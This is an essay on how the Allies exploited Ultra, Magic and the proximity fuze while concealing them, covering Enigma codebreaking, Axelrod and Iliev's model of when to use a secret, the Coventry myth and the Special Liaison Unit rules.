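# Using a secret technological advantage without revealing it: Ultra, Magic and the proximity fuze

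## What the Allies kept secret and how each secret could have been lost

During the Second World War, Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from the enemy's high-grade ciphers, especially those of the German Enigma machine. Magic was the American name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers. The proximity fuze, which the Allies invented during the war, was a small radio in a shell that detonated it near its target. The three had little in common technically, but each would have lost much of its value if Germany or Japan had discovered it. Allied commanders therefore had to weigh the benefit of using a secret against the risk of revealing it.

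### How Enigma enciphered a message

An Enigma operator saw a keyboard and a panel of lamps. Each key press sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped certain letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wheels whose internal wiring joined each of twenty-six contacts on one side to a different contact on the other. A reflecting plate sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by another path to light the lamp of the cipher letter. The rotors moved as the operator typed, so pressing the same key again usually lit a different lamp. Some letters appear far more often than others in ordinary writing, and codebreakers had long used this to guess which letter each cipher letter stood for. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains that Enigma removed this clue because its cipher letters came out about equally often.

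The receiver needed the same type of machine as the sender, with the same settings. A key list gave the settings for each day: which rotors to use and in what order, how to turn the adjustable ring on each one, and which letters to connect on the plugboard. The sending clerk then chose the rotors' starting position for each message.

The Germans changed the settings daily to limit how much the enemy could read after a capture. In a Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) said they assumed that some machines would be captured in wartime and accepted that this would let the enemy read some traffic, in one place and for a time. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Because the settings changed, a captured key list was soon out of date. The Germans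 limited the loss further by dividing their traffic among separate Enigma networks, each with its own key. At one point about fifty were running, for the army, air force, navy, railways and secret service. Reading one day's air force messages therefore gave no direct way into the next day's, or into naval messages sent the same day.

### How the codebreakers recovered the settings

Polish mathematicians were the first to break Enigma. In the 1930s Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors using equations and documents that Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher agency, had sold to French intelligence. The Poles built copies of Enigma and a machine, the bomba, that ran through the more than 17,000 possible rotor positions. It searched for patterns in the indicator, the group of letters at the head of each message that gave the receiver the starting position. In 1938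 the Germans increased the number of rotors from three to five. Enigma still used three at a time, but the number of possible arrangements rose from six to sixty, which was more than the Polish machines could handle. In July 1939, with invasion close, the Poles showed all their work to the British and French.

Alan Turing, who joined Bletchley that September, thought it risky to rely on the indicator because the Germans had already changed the procedure once. His machine, the bombe, worked from guessed text instead. An analyst guessed that a phrase appeared at a particular place in a message and wrote it above the cipher letters, pairing each guessed letter with the one below. The bombe, a one-ton cabinet of rotating drums that imitated dozens of Enigmas, ran through the rotor positions and rejected those that could not produce these pairs. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician,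 added a board that exploited the fact that plugboard connections worked both ways, so if A was connected to E, E was connected to A. According to Wilcox, this cut the surviving positions from thousands to a few, which staff could test on a replica Enigma. The first operational bombes reached Bletchley in August 1940.

Good guesses often came from German habits. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes whole messages going out word for word on several networks, so that a text Bletchley had read on one became the guess for another. For most keys outside the air force, though, guesses and machines were not enough at first. Hinsley, whose jobs included helping to arrange captures, stressed that Bletchley had to capture settings before the bombes could break these keys. Naval Enigma was especially hard because it had eight rotors to choose from and a codebook underneath the cipher. In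 May 1941 a British boarding party took an Enigma, codebooks and key lists from the submarine U-110. Hinsley dates the reading of naval Enigma from June, Ratcliff from August, probably because Hinsley includes the weeks when Bletchley was working directly from the captured lists.

Hinsley recalled that the highest-priority keys changed at midnight and that, when the system was at its best, Bletchley had broken them by breakfast. It could then read the rest of the day's traffic on those keys as soon as it came in. He also thought the Germans had been "almost right" to believe Enigma was secure, and that the ciphers had nearly escaped being broken.

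### Purple, JN-25 and the names

Japan's diplomats and navy used different systems. The diplomats had a cipher machine that American codebreakers nicknamed Purple. The Foreign Ministry introduced it at its most important embassies in February 1939, while other posts kept an older machine, Red, whose messages the US Army could already read. NSA's *Red and Purple* (2021) lists the mistakes that followed. Purple enciphered six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty, and the ministry often sent the same message in both systems, so codebreakers could use the Red version to guess the text of the Purple one. By September 1940 the Army's team knew enough to build a working copy from telephone switches, although, according to NSA's *The Magic of Purple* (2021), no Westerner had seen the original.

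The Japanese navy's main operational code, which the Americans called JN-25, used two books. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook of about 27,500 entries and wrote down its number. He then disguised the numbers by adding others from a second book, which had 300 pages with 100 random five-digit numbers on each. American analysts had to find where in the second book the clerk had started and strip off the added numbers before they could begin to guess what the code groups meant. The Japanese replaced the second book repeatedly, and each change sent the codebreakers back almost to the beginning, according to NSA's *JN-25* (2021). The last change before Pearl Harbor came on 4 December 1941. By August of that year, with Washington's main effort going into Purple, the codebreakers had recovered only some 2,000 code groups, mostly numerals and stock phrases.

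In early 1942, the US Navy solved enough of the Japanese naval code JN-25 to learn of the plan to attack Midway. *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 1993) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, giving communications intelligence a "major share of the credit" for the victory there.

The Allies did not use the names "Ultra" and "Magic" consistently. The British Admiralty first used "Ultra" in May 1940, according to Drea, in *ULTRA*. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, adds that it began as a naval security marking, while the army, the air force and Churchill each had their own terms. Drea says agreements in 1942 and 1943 made the term universal, whereas Deutsch dates its general use to 1944. William Friedman, the U.S. Army's chief codebreaker, who supposedly liked to call his staff magicians, chose "Magic". Strictly it meant diplomatic decrypts,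 but the archive catalogue AIM25 notes that people at the time also applied it to Japanese military ones. In June 1943 the U.S. War Department (1943) approved a division of labour that made the Americans mainly responsible for Japanese military and air traffic, and the British for German and Italian.

The proximity fuze was a different sort of secret because it was a physical object. It sent out radio waves and detonated the shell when the echo grew strong enough, at about 70 feet from an aircraft according to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that developed the fuze. Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* reports that even putting the word "proximity" next to "fuze" was classified, so everyone said "VT fuze".

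| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1939 | Polish codebreakers share their Enigma work with Britain and France | Wilcox |
| May 1940 | Bletchley begins unbroken reading of the German air force cipher | Drea |
| September 1940 | The US Army's codebreakers solve Purple | NSA |
| May 1941 | The Royal Navy captures U-110 with its codebooks and key lists | Wilcox |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; the Allies are reading no high-level Japanese military cipher | Drea |
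| February 1942 | Atlantic U-boats adopt a four-rotor Enigma, which Bletchley cannot read until December | Hinsley |
| June 1942 | The US Navy wins at Midway with warning from JN-25 decrypts | Parker |
| January 1943 | USS Helena shoots down a Japanese dive bomber with proximity-fuzed shells | Kolakowski |
| May 1943 | Germany begins withdrawing its U-boats from the North Atlantic | Wilcox |
| June 1944 | The Allies land in Normandy | Hinsley |
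| December 1944 | American artillery fires proximity-fuzed shells in the Battle of the Bulge | Kolakowski |
| Summer 1945 | The Allies can solve all major Japanese army and navy codes | Drea |

### What the enemy could have done about it

The advantages in this table lasted only while the enemy kept operating as before, unlike a larger fleet, which remains an advantage even when the enemy knows its size.

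The obvious response to a broken cipher was to fix or replace it, with new settings, stricter operators, extra rotors, a new codebook or another machine. Hinsley judged that if the Germans had ever confirmed their suspicions, they would have taken "not easy but not impossible steps" to make Enigma safe. This was difficult partly because so many people shared the machine. When Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wanted better security, he could add only a thin fourth rotor, because his boats still had to exchange messages with the rest of the navy. Even that change kept Bletchley from reading U-boat traffic for most of 1942.

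Instead of repairing a broken cipher, an enemy could move its messages from radio to landlines, which listeners in England could not hear. Hinsley said the German high command normally used landlines and moved more traffic to radio partly because bombing had damaged them. An enemy could also keep using the cipher and send false messages through it. Deutsch describes a moment in 1941 when the British had to wonder whether this was happening. Ultra had shown that General Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, had orders to wait until May before attacking, but he attacked in March. Rommel had ignored his orders, though nobody reading the decrypts could be sure of that at the time.

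In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run the American codebreaking bureau after the First World War, published a book about its successes. NSA's *Red and Purple* links the embarrassment it caused to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's growing use of cipher machines, while NSA's *Early Japanese Systems* (2021) calls the connection only possible. The caution seems right, because many countries were moving to machines anyway. Ciphers also changed without any leak. The Poles lost their method of reading Enigma when the Germans upgraded it in 1938, and new JN-25 codebooks came often enough to look routine. Secrecy could not prevent these changes, but it protected the Allies from an enemy who knew a system had been broken and could change it to defeat their particular method.

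The US Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that an enemy who recovered a proximity fuze could copy it or find a countermeasure. If the enemy repaired a broken cipher, the Allies would be about where they had started, but a copied fuze could have been used in German shells fired at Allied bombers. The enemy might also have jammed the fuze. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked Winfield Salisbury, a radar-jamming specialist at Harvard, to try to defeat it before the enemy did. Merle Tuve, the head of the fuze programme, insisted that nobody could jam it. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo* reports that Salisbury had developed a jammer within two weeks, but Salisbury's *Proximity Fuse Jamming* begins the story with his chief showing him the actual parts. The two weeks therefore suggest how fast a well-equipped enemy might have built a jammer after recovering a fuze, but give little indication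 of how long it would have taken an enemy who had only seen aircraft shot down.

### Existence, method and use

The Allies could keep three kinds of secret, and losing one did not always expose the others. They could hide that a capability existed at all, as they did with the fuze, which had an uninformative name. They could hide the method, so that an enemy who knew something was possible did not know how it was done or how often. Or they could hide a particular use, so that nobody connected a sunken tanker with a decrypt.

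The most important secret about Enigma was that the Allies were reading it. A firm belief that someone was reading their messages would have been enough for the Germans to change their rotors, even if they didn't understand the bombe. Hiding the method still helped. German experts knew that a captured machine and key list would open some traffic for a while, but they did not imagine machinery that could find new settings day after day. They could therefore accept that some messages had been read without suspecting that the Allies were reading Enigma regularly. The proximity fuze was closer to the opposite case, where the method matters more than its existence. Enemy airmen might notice that anti-aircraft fire had become deadlier, but copying the fuze required a specimen, and jamming it required at least knowing that it worked by radio.

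Hiding the use of a secret was the hard part, because the Allies had to act on it to benefit, and the enemy could see what they did. The enemy might notice that a convoy had changed course, or that an aircraft had met a supply ship a few hours out of port. Wilcox describes a British rule against acting on Ultra alone without first giving the Germans another explanation for the action. Most often this was a reconnaissance plane sent to "find" what Bletchley had already read about. The Germans could still see the attack, but the flight concealed how the British had known where to look.

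## When using a secret is worth the risk of losing it

Sending a reconnaissance plane ahead of an attack made the Germans less likely to suspect that Enigma had been broken, but it did not remove the risk, and someone still had to judge whether attacking a particular supply ship was worth that risk. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, treated this as one case of a general problem. He argued that anyone who has a broken code, a spy, a double agent or a new weapon must choose between using it now, which usually risks revealing it, and saving it for a more important occasion that may come later.

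Waiting also has a downside, which Axelrod illustrated with a dice game. The player pays for every roll, stops when satisfied and collects a prize that depends on the last roll. His figures fit a price of $3.50 a roll and a prize of $3 for each spot. Someone who always stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. Someone who holds out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the prize. The best plan is to stop at a three or higher, which makes $8.25 on average. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is always to wait until the stakes reach some threshold and then act. He also showed that a threshold is not always best in a broader class of models.

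Unlike the player's one prize, a broken cipher can be used again if the enemy does not notice. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) includes this possibility in its model. The paper is about secret flaws in an opponent's software, which the opponent may find and repair at any time, but the mathematics is not specific to computers.

### The rule

Time runs in periods, such as years, and the model needs five quantities:

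- *s*, the stakes: the gain from using the secret in the present period. The holder knows today's stakes, but only the probabilities of future ones.
- *V*, the value of still holding the secret at the start of a period, before learning that period's stakes.
- *w*, the discount: the worth of a gain next period as a fraction of the same gain now.
- *P*, which Axelrod and Iliev call Persistence: the chance that the secret survives to the next period if the holder does not use it.
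- *S*, or Stealth: the chance that it survives if the holder does use it.

Using the secret brings *s* now, plus a chance *S* of still having something worth *V* next period. After discounting, the total is *s* + *wSV*. Holding back brings nothing now but a better chance of keeping the secret, worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when

*s* + *wSV* > *wPV*, which is the same as *s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

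The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the secret. It depends on *P* − *S*, the extra risk that comes from using the secret, rather than the total risk of losing it. If the Germans were certain to replace a cipher next month anyway, the Allies lost nothing by revealing this month that they had broken it. With perfect cover, *S* equals *P*, so the expected loss is zero and any gain justifies using the secret.

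*V* depends in turn on how often the holder plans to use the secret. Take a holder who acts whenever the stakes reach a threshold. Let *q* be the chance that they reach it in a given period, and *G* the average stakes when they do. Then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

Collecting the terms in *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

This is Axelrod and Iliev's formula. They find the best threshold by working out *V* for each possible one and taking the highest.

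### A worked example

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each period, and *w* and *P* are both 0.95. The table compares a secret with a 50% chance of surviving each use to one with a 90% chance.

| Use the secret on a roll of | *V* if *S* = 0.5 | *V* if *S* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6.7 | 24.1 |
| 2 or more | 7.3 | **24.3** |
| 3 or more | 7.8 | 23.2 |
| 4 or more | **8.0** | 20.6 |
| 5 or more | 7.6 | 16.2 |
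| 6 only | 5.9 | 9.5 |

With *S* at 0.5, the best *V* is about 8.0 and the expected loss from using the secret is 0.95 × 0.45 × 8.0, or about 3.4. The holder should therefore pass up an opportunity worth three and act on one worth four. With *S* at 0.9, *V* rises to about 24.3 but the expected loss falls to about 1.2, so the holder should pass up only opportunities worth one. Good cover thus triples the value of the secret and lets the holder use it more often. It also raises the average number of uses the secret lasts for from about two to about nine.

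Saving the well-covered secret for sixes gives up more than half its value, while using it every time loses almost nothing. That result depends on the even spread of stakes. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the biggest events in international affairs matter far more than ordinary ones, and they suggest replacing the six faces with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If *S* is 0.5, the holder should then wait for a 16 or a 32. Using the secret at every opportunity would cut its value from about 33 to 20.

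High *P* and high *S* both make a secret more valuable, but a holder who expects the secret to last has more reason to wait for a better occasion, while one who expects it to survive use has less. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four unrepaired software flaws, and the repair of any one could have made it useless, so its Persistence was probably low. Its designers made it hard to notice by damaging centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing wrong, and it went undetected for 17 months. Both features favoured early use, and the attackers apparently did use it early. Axelrod and Iliev estimated the two quantities after the event, so the case illustrates their model more than it tests it.

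An opponent who follows the rule will save a fragile secret until the stakes are high, so a long period without surprises is poor evidence that they have no such secret. Axelrod thought leaders were likely to be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes became high.

### Coventry, November 1940

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers wrecked the centre of Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. Gilbert (2008), the official biographer of Prime Minister Winston Churchill, writes that 300 bombers took part and 507 civilians were killed. An official despatch in The Gazette puts the force at nearly 500 aircraft and lists 21 important factories as severely damaged. According to a popular story, Churchill knew from Ultra that the bombers were coming and let the city burn so that the Germans would not suspect he was reading their messages.

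McIver's *Myth* (2002) traces the story to three books. F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, the first book to reveal that the Allies had broken the German ciphers. Writing from memory, he said that the name Coventry had appeared in a decrypt at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid and that he had telephoned it to Downing Street. Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* said that Churchill had two days' warning. In *A Man Called Intrepid* (1976), William Stevenson added a scene in which the intelligence chief Sir William Stephenson advised Churchill to leave the people of Coventry to their fate. The three accounts disagree on when the warning came and who delivered it. The historians Michael Howard and David Kahn had already disputed the claim when Axelrod wrote his 1979 article, and he cited them alongside Cave Brown.

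An Air Staff note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"* records that by 12 November the British expected a very heavy raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, around the full moon. A decrypt had mentioned four numbered target areas but not their locations. *Misdirection*, part of an online history of the raid, explains that analysts had a captured German map with places numbered one to four, all in London and the south-east, and wrongly assumed that the numbers in the decrypt referred to the same places.

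Some evidence did point to Coventry. A captured airman told his cellmate, a British informer, about a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham. Air Intelligence distrusted the airman because he was an untested source and other information seemed to indicate London. McIver also cites a decrypt of 12 November that mentioned a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but nobody connected it with Moonlight Sonata. The British can fairly be blamed for misreading this evidence, which is a different charge from sacrificing the city.

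Winterbotham's telephone call is especially hard to believe. According to *Wednesday 13 November*, from the same online history, Bletchley had temporarily lost the German air force keys. It issued no report between the early hours of 13 November and the early hours of the 15th, after the bombing had begun. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, said there had been no such message and recalled travelling home that evening wondering where the raid would be.

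Churchill's briefing gave the target as "probably in the vicinity of London", adding that the Air Staff hoped to get instructions out in time if it proved to be Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere. According to Gilbert, Churchill left for the country that afternoon, read the latest intelligence in his car and told the driver to turn back, because he did not want to be away while London was under attack. He sent two secretaries to a deep shelter and went up to the Air Ministry roof to wait for the bombers.

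The Air Staff had meanwhile acted on the warning. At three in the morning on 14 November it issued orders for a counter-plan, Cold Water, which called for jamming the radio beams that guided the bombers, attacking the beam transmitters near Cherbourg, patrolling over German airfields and concentrating night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raid. The Air Ministry put the plan into effect when the beams showed that Coventry was the target. Gilbert says Cold Water also brought in fire engines from surrounding towns, though the main measures in the Air Staff's note are all military. Coventry already had 40 heavy anti-aircraft guns, and twelve lighter ones had arrived on 12 November. Gilbert traces the strengthening of the defences to an order Churchill gave after an earlier raid, so the added defences do not suggest that he knew about this one.

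*Misdirection* emphasizes a warning by the director of home operations that casualties would be high whatever the air force did. That seems weak evidence against the story, since an official who had decided to sacrifice a city might have written the same thing. The orders for Cold Water are much better evidence. So is the diary of John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, who wrote on the afternoon of the raid that the Air Ministry was having difficulty determining the exact destination.

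Colville later wrote that "no dilemma arose", and by the rule he was right. A holder needs to know what is at stake that day, and on 14 November nobody in London knew what a warning to Coventry was worth until the beams revealed the target. The British could also act on the beams without exposing Enigma. Hinsley, the official historian, even said there was "no substance" to claims that Ultra had been of value during the Blitz. This is slightly too strong, because decrypts had told British listeners which tuning signal to expect before the raid, although the signal did not identify the city.

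Suppose, though, that a decrypt had named Coventry two days ahead. Extra guns and fighters would have revealed little, since the raid of 2 November had been the city's sixteenth in a month and the Germans would have expected the British to defend it. *P* − *S* would have been close to zero, so the rule favours using the warning. An evacuation would have been far more conspicuous. If it had saved 500 lives but added five percentage points to the risk of losing Ultra, then with *w* at 0.95, not evacuating would have been right only if *V* was above roughly 10,500 lives. A figure of that size is not absurd, since Hinsley believed that without Ultra the Allies might have had to put off the Normandy landings until 1946. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot rule out that the city was sacrificed, as the story claims. The evidence against the story comes from the documents.

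### What the model leaves out

The rule gives an exact answer only to someone who knows *P* and *S*, and the Allies did not. Axelrod and Iliev admit that estimating them is an important unsolved problem, even for software, where some records exist. They cite research showing that attacks through previously unknown flaws lasted an average of 312 days, and that outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers over three years. Nobody had comparable figures for broken ciphers. The Allies also learned little when a use seemed to go unnoticed, because a German officer might have become suspicious without yet acting on it. *S* also changed with repeated use, because a tenth lucky interception would be harder to explain as chance than the first.

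Losing a secret was also less final than Axelrod assumed. Bletchley eventually regained the ability to read the U-boat cipher, which it had lost in 1942, so the loss from exposure was sometimes a long gap in intelligence rather than the whole of *V*. Future stakes were less random, too, because the Allies knew that they would eventually have to invade France. That gave them a reason to be more careful in 1943 than the average value of past occasions would suggest. Sinking a general's fuel supply also changes what is at stake in the next battle, whereas Axelrod treated the stakes as independent of earlier decisions.

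Another difficulty is that *s* and *V* have to be in the same unit. When commanders held back, particular people whom they might have warned could die, while the benefit went to unknown people later in the war and might never come. The model counts those deaths as a gain forgone, like a low roll that the player lets pass. Axelrod argued in a footnote that deceiving an enemy in wartime is hardly immoral, but that leaves open whether a government may withhold a warning from its own citizens. Colville's account suggests that officials accepted some restraint of this kind as normal. He says everyone involved knew that "German suspicions must not be aroused for the sake of ephemeral advantages", and the Allies also put this principle into written rules.

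The model also assumes a single owner who receives every gain and bears every loss, but Ultra served many commanders at once. In the example with *S* at 0.5, a sole owner should wait for a four. A commander who cared about only a tenth of the loss would count the loss from using the secret as about 0.3 and act on any roll, leaving the others to bear most of the damage. Even careful users could together destroy the secret. If ten commanders each used it once in the same period, with a 90% chance of escaping notice each time, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving. The British and American navies later disagreed over this kind of shared risk in the Atlantic, where one navy's attacks on U-boats could lead both to lose access to the cipher. Leaving each commander to apply the rule alone would therefore have exposed Ultra too often, so someone with a view of all the users had to control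 who received it and what they did with it.

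## Who was allowed to know: Special Liaison Units and the rules for recipients

In the autumn of 1940, Churchill saw how many people were reading Enigma decrypts and began demanding tighter control. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) quotes his minute of 16 October to General Hastings Ismay, who ran his Defence Office, in which he complained of the "vast congregation" allowed to see this material. Churchill thought the Air Ministry the worst offender and marked names for removal. He also added four people: the First Lord of the Admiralty, the Secretary of State for War, and the heads of Fighter Command and Bomber Command. He wrote that the First Lord must of course know everything his subordinates knew, which suggests that some of them had been better informed than he was. The two air commanders had to open the boxes of decrypts themselves and tell nobody under them. Within three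 weeks, officials had fixed the number of recipients at thirty-one.

A short list of recipients helps protect a secret because each extra person could leak it. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 3% with thirty-one people and 63% with a thousand. In terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, a short list mainly raises Persistence, the chance that a secret survives while nobody is using it.

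But far more than thirty-one people had to act on the decrypts. In his minute, Churchill asked for "machinery" that would give everyone else only the information their duties required. In September 1941 he found that a summary of decrypts about German fuel ships bound from Naples to the North African port of Bardia was going to minor headquarters in the Western Desert. He complained of "a dangerously large circulation" to the chiefs of staff and to Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). He argued that only the three commanders-in-chief needed to know, because "they can give orders without giving reasons".

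Churchill was just as strict at home. His decrypts came in locked buff boxes to which only he had the key, and his private secretaries did not know what was in them. One secretary, John Martin, drove with him to Bletchley that same month but stayed outside and had no idea what went on there.

The British had also tried to protect the source by lying to readers about it. NSA's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, an American study of about 1951, reports that early in the war they passed off all their high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, recalled that some readers knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it and sometimes used them badly, but Bletchley had no control over people it had officially told nothing. The rest believed the story and threw the reports away as the work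 of "untrustworthy scoundrels". The British dropped the pretence by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons rather than because it had failed as cover. Tiltman's account shows the advantage of formally telling a few people the truth, since they could judge how far to trust a report and their superiors could hold them to rules about using it.

### One message, from Bletchley to destruction

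Commanders in the field received Ultra through Special Liaison Units (SLUs). F. W. Winterbotham, whose memory of the Coventry raid was unreliable, created the units and, according to Crypto Museum's *Frederick Winterbotham*, reported directly to the head of MI6. Pen & Sword's page for his memoir, *The Ultra Secret*, traces the units to April 1940 and describes them as small teams of air force officers and enlisted men.

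Suppose that in late 1944 Bletchley read a message about a German division moving towards an American army. Hut 3, which prepared army and air force decrypts for distribution, decided which headquarters should receive it. The section reported the facts and left others to estimate what the Germans intended. Staff then enciphered the report in an Allied system. According to Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021), operators at Whaddon Hall, near Bletchley, sent it to the field by radio in Morse code.

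The second encipherment was essential because a German who read an Allied signal repeating the contents of a German one would have understood at once how the Allies knew. The Allies used either a one-time pad, which has sheets of random figures that sender and receiver use once and then destroy, or a cipher machine such as the British Typex with settings reserved for Ultra. They could skip this step only on a few routes at home, such as a teleprinter line that nobody could tap or a trusted officer travelling a short distance. The rules forbade carrying Ultra by air where a forced landing might put it in neutral or enemy territory.

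At the army's headquarters, radio operators attached to the SLU took down the signal and the SLU deciphered it. According to *Ultra (cryptography)*, the standard procedure was for the liaison officer to hand the recipient a summary, stay while he read it, then take it back and destroy it. The routine was slightly different at American headquarters, where the SLU usually made four deliveries a day and brought the most urgent messages immediately. An American intelligence officer signed for each message and, when he had finished with it, destroyed it or gave it back for destruction.

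The SLU kept a log of every copy, so it knew what it had to recover. Headquarters below an army group (several armies under one commander) could not keep original messages, but they could ask Bletchley about an old one. Recipients could not carry messages outside the headquarters or forward them. If a general thought a colleague should see something, he had to ask the SLU or Bletchley to send it.

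### The rules of March 1944

The Anglo-American agreement of 1943 provided for "special channels" to commanders in the field, according to the U.S. War Department's summary. On 15 March 1944, less than three months before the Normandy landings, the Allies issued one set of rules for British and American recipients in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. The rules, reprinted in the 1951 study in NSA's files, start from the risk that a leak at any one point could cut off the source worldwide. The governing test was whether an officer had an "absolute need to know" to do his job.

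| Level | Who could see Ultra |
|---|---|
| Ministries and departments | Staff officers whose minister or department head considered the information vital to their duties |
| Army group and above | The commander, the chief of staff, the senior officers for intelligence, operations and planning, and the senior signals officers |
| Army | The commander, the chief of staff, the senior intelligence and operations officers, and any extra intelligence officers the commander specifically approved |
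| Corps | Normally nobody; a few senior officers if the corps was operating independently and the army group commander gave permission |
| Navy | Commanders-in-chief, selected admirals and the senior staff they approved |

Air force commands followed a similar pattern. The Admiralty ran its own Ultra service for ships because it could not put an SLU aboard every flagship.

Before a new recipient saw any of the material, even if he held one of these posts, an SLU officer or a senior staff officer explained the source and the regulations to him. He then signed a form saying that he had read the regulations and understood the penalties for breaking the secrecy laws, both during the war and after it. When a listed post changed hands, the commander had to vouch personally for the new holder. To add an officer in any other post, the commander had to apply through the SLU to London or Washington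 and give reasons. Each SLU kept a list of recipients by name and sent every change to London and Washington, so that both had a complete record of who knew.

An officer who left his post lost his access and signed another undertaking. Under the rules, it was "highly undesirable" to move him to a job where the enemy might capture him. This must have been awkward for an army, since an able staff officer might well have been promoted next to a fighting command. Commanders also had to keep SLUs away from any probable risk of capture, and each SLU's senior officer had to destroy all messages and cipher material if the enemy came too close.

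A summary that drew on even one Ultra decrypt came under the same rules as the decrypt itself, unless the information had also come from another source. Staffs therefore had to keep Ultra separate from ordinary intelligence unless they absolutely had to combine the two. Results from simpler enemy ciphers and from the study of radio traffic had their own code words, Pearl and Thumb, and could go down to corps. Officers there could read a good deal of signals intelligence without learning that the Allies were reading Enigma. Orders based on Ultra could go to any unit if the wording gave no hint of the source.

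In July 1944 the U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) extended much the same system to the Pacific and Asia. The regulations state that no officer was entitled to Ultra solely because of his post, and they normally confined reading and discussion to a reserved room. In place of SLUs, American headquarters in those theatres had Special Security Officers. The army's intelligence chief in Washington appointed them, so these officers, like Winterbotham's in Europe, did not owe their jobs to the generals who received the intelligence.

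### Marshall's American representatives

On the day the European rules came out, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote to General Dwight Eisenhower, who was to command the invasion. *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower* (Marshall, 1944) set out how American field commands would receive Ultra. The British would continue to supply and control the SLUs, whose staff would include some American officers. Marshall also assigned at least one specially trained American officer to each American command that received Ultra. These representatives were to evaluate the messages, present them to the commander and his cleared staff, combine them with other intelligence and advise on using them without endangering the source. British commands left this work to their regular intelligence staff.

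After Germany's surrender the representatives wrote informal reports, and an American review of these survives in the NSA's records. About 28 men had served in Europe at some point. Only two were regular soldiers. Most were lawyers in civilian life, and the rest included teachers, reporters, an engineer and a company executive. The War Department had chosen them through personal interviews and extensive investigation, paying little attention to the army's classification records. Lawyers seem well suited to the job, which consisted largely of weighing evidence and telling important people what the rules prohibited.

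They trained in Hut 3, and a few also visited headquarters in the Mediterranean. Some found this preparation entirely satisfactory, but others felt their lack of a military background, and one thought some experience as a "soldier" would have helped. Intelligence officers in the Mediterranean went further, telling a visiting American that nobody should handle Ultra without wide experience of ordinary combat intelligence. One warned that Ultra could mislead a beginner as often as it enlightened him.

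A representative worked from a private office, often a guarded tent or trailer, with a small safe and maps on folding boards that locked shut. Each morning he briefed the recipients for 15 to 30 minutes. A few representatives found at first that they had to put on a "show" to hold the generals' attention. The representative worked long hours seven days a week and was practically the only man on the staff with nobody to relieve him. He never used more than 5–10% of the entries in his extensive card indexes and notebooks, but he kept them because questions raised by a new message usually had to be answered at once.

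Most of the representatives valued their semi-independence. They belonged to the War Department's intelligence office in London and were only on loan to the command, so they were better placed to enforce the rules against officers who outranked them. At least one disagreed and wanted to join the command's intelligence section fully, and the review suggests that treating Ultra as "a separate profession" held back intelligence work in general. The separation still had a clear security purpose, because the representative's duties included protecting Ultra for all the other commands that relied on it. But he worked under the command's own intelligence chief and could only advise, which weakened his position.

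### How the rules worked in practice

Some of the precautions made Ultra less useful. SLUs at army headquarters had to use one-time pads instead of cipher machines, a rule that dated from the North African campaign, when the enemy might have overrun such a headquarters. With a machine, the same number of people could handle at least three times as many messages. Bad weather also garbled more of the pad traffic, and the errors were harder to correct, so SLUs sometimes had to delay important items. By the campaign in western Europe, the danger had largely passed. Army group headquarters, which had the faster machines, sometimes set up level with the armies or even ahead of them. The reviewers were right to call the rule arbitrary in such cases, because the armies needed speed more than the army groups did.

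Early on, one SLU sometimes served both an army and its supporting air command, to economize. The two headquarters could be many miles apart, so a representative might spend much of his day fetching and returning messages, and some information may have arrived too late to use. The reviewers wanted a separate SLU at every command that had a representative.

The list of recipients also tended to include the wrong people, because it went by job title and titles often gave little idea of who did what. The representatives most often wanted to add the officer who chose targets, the head of the section that tracked enemy units and the chief of signals intelligence, all of whom could have combined Ultra with other evidence. They suggested clearing only the commander and his intelligence chief at first, then adding others once the representative had seen how the staff worked.

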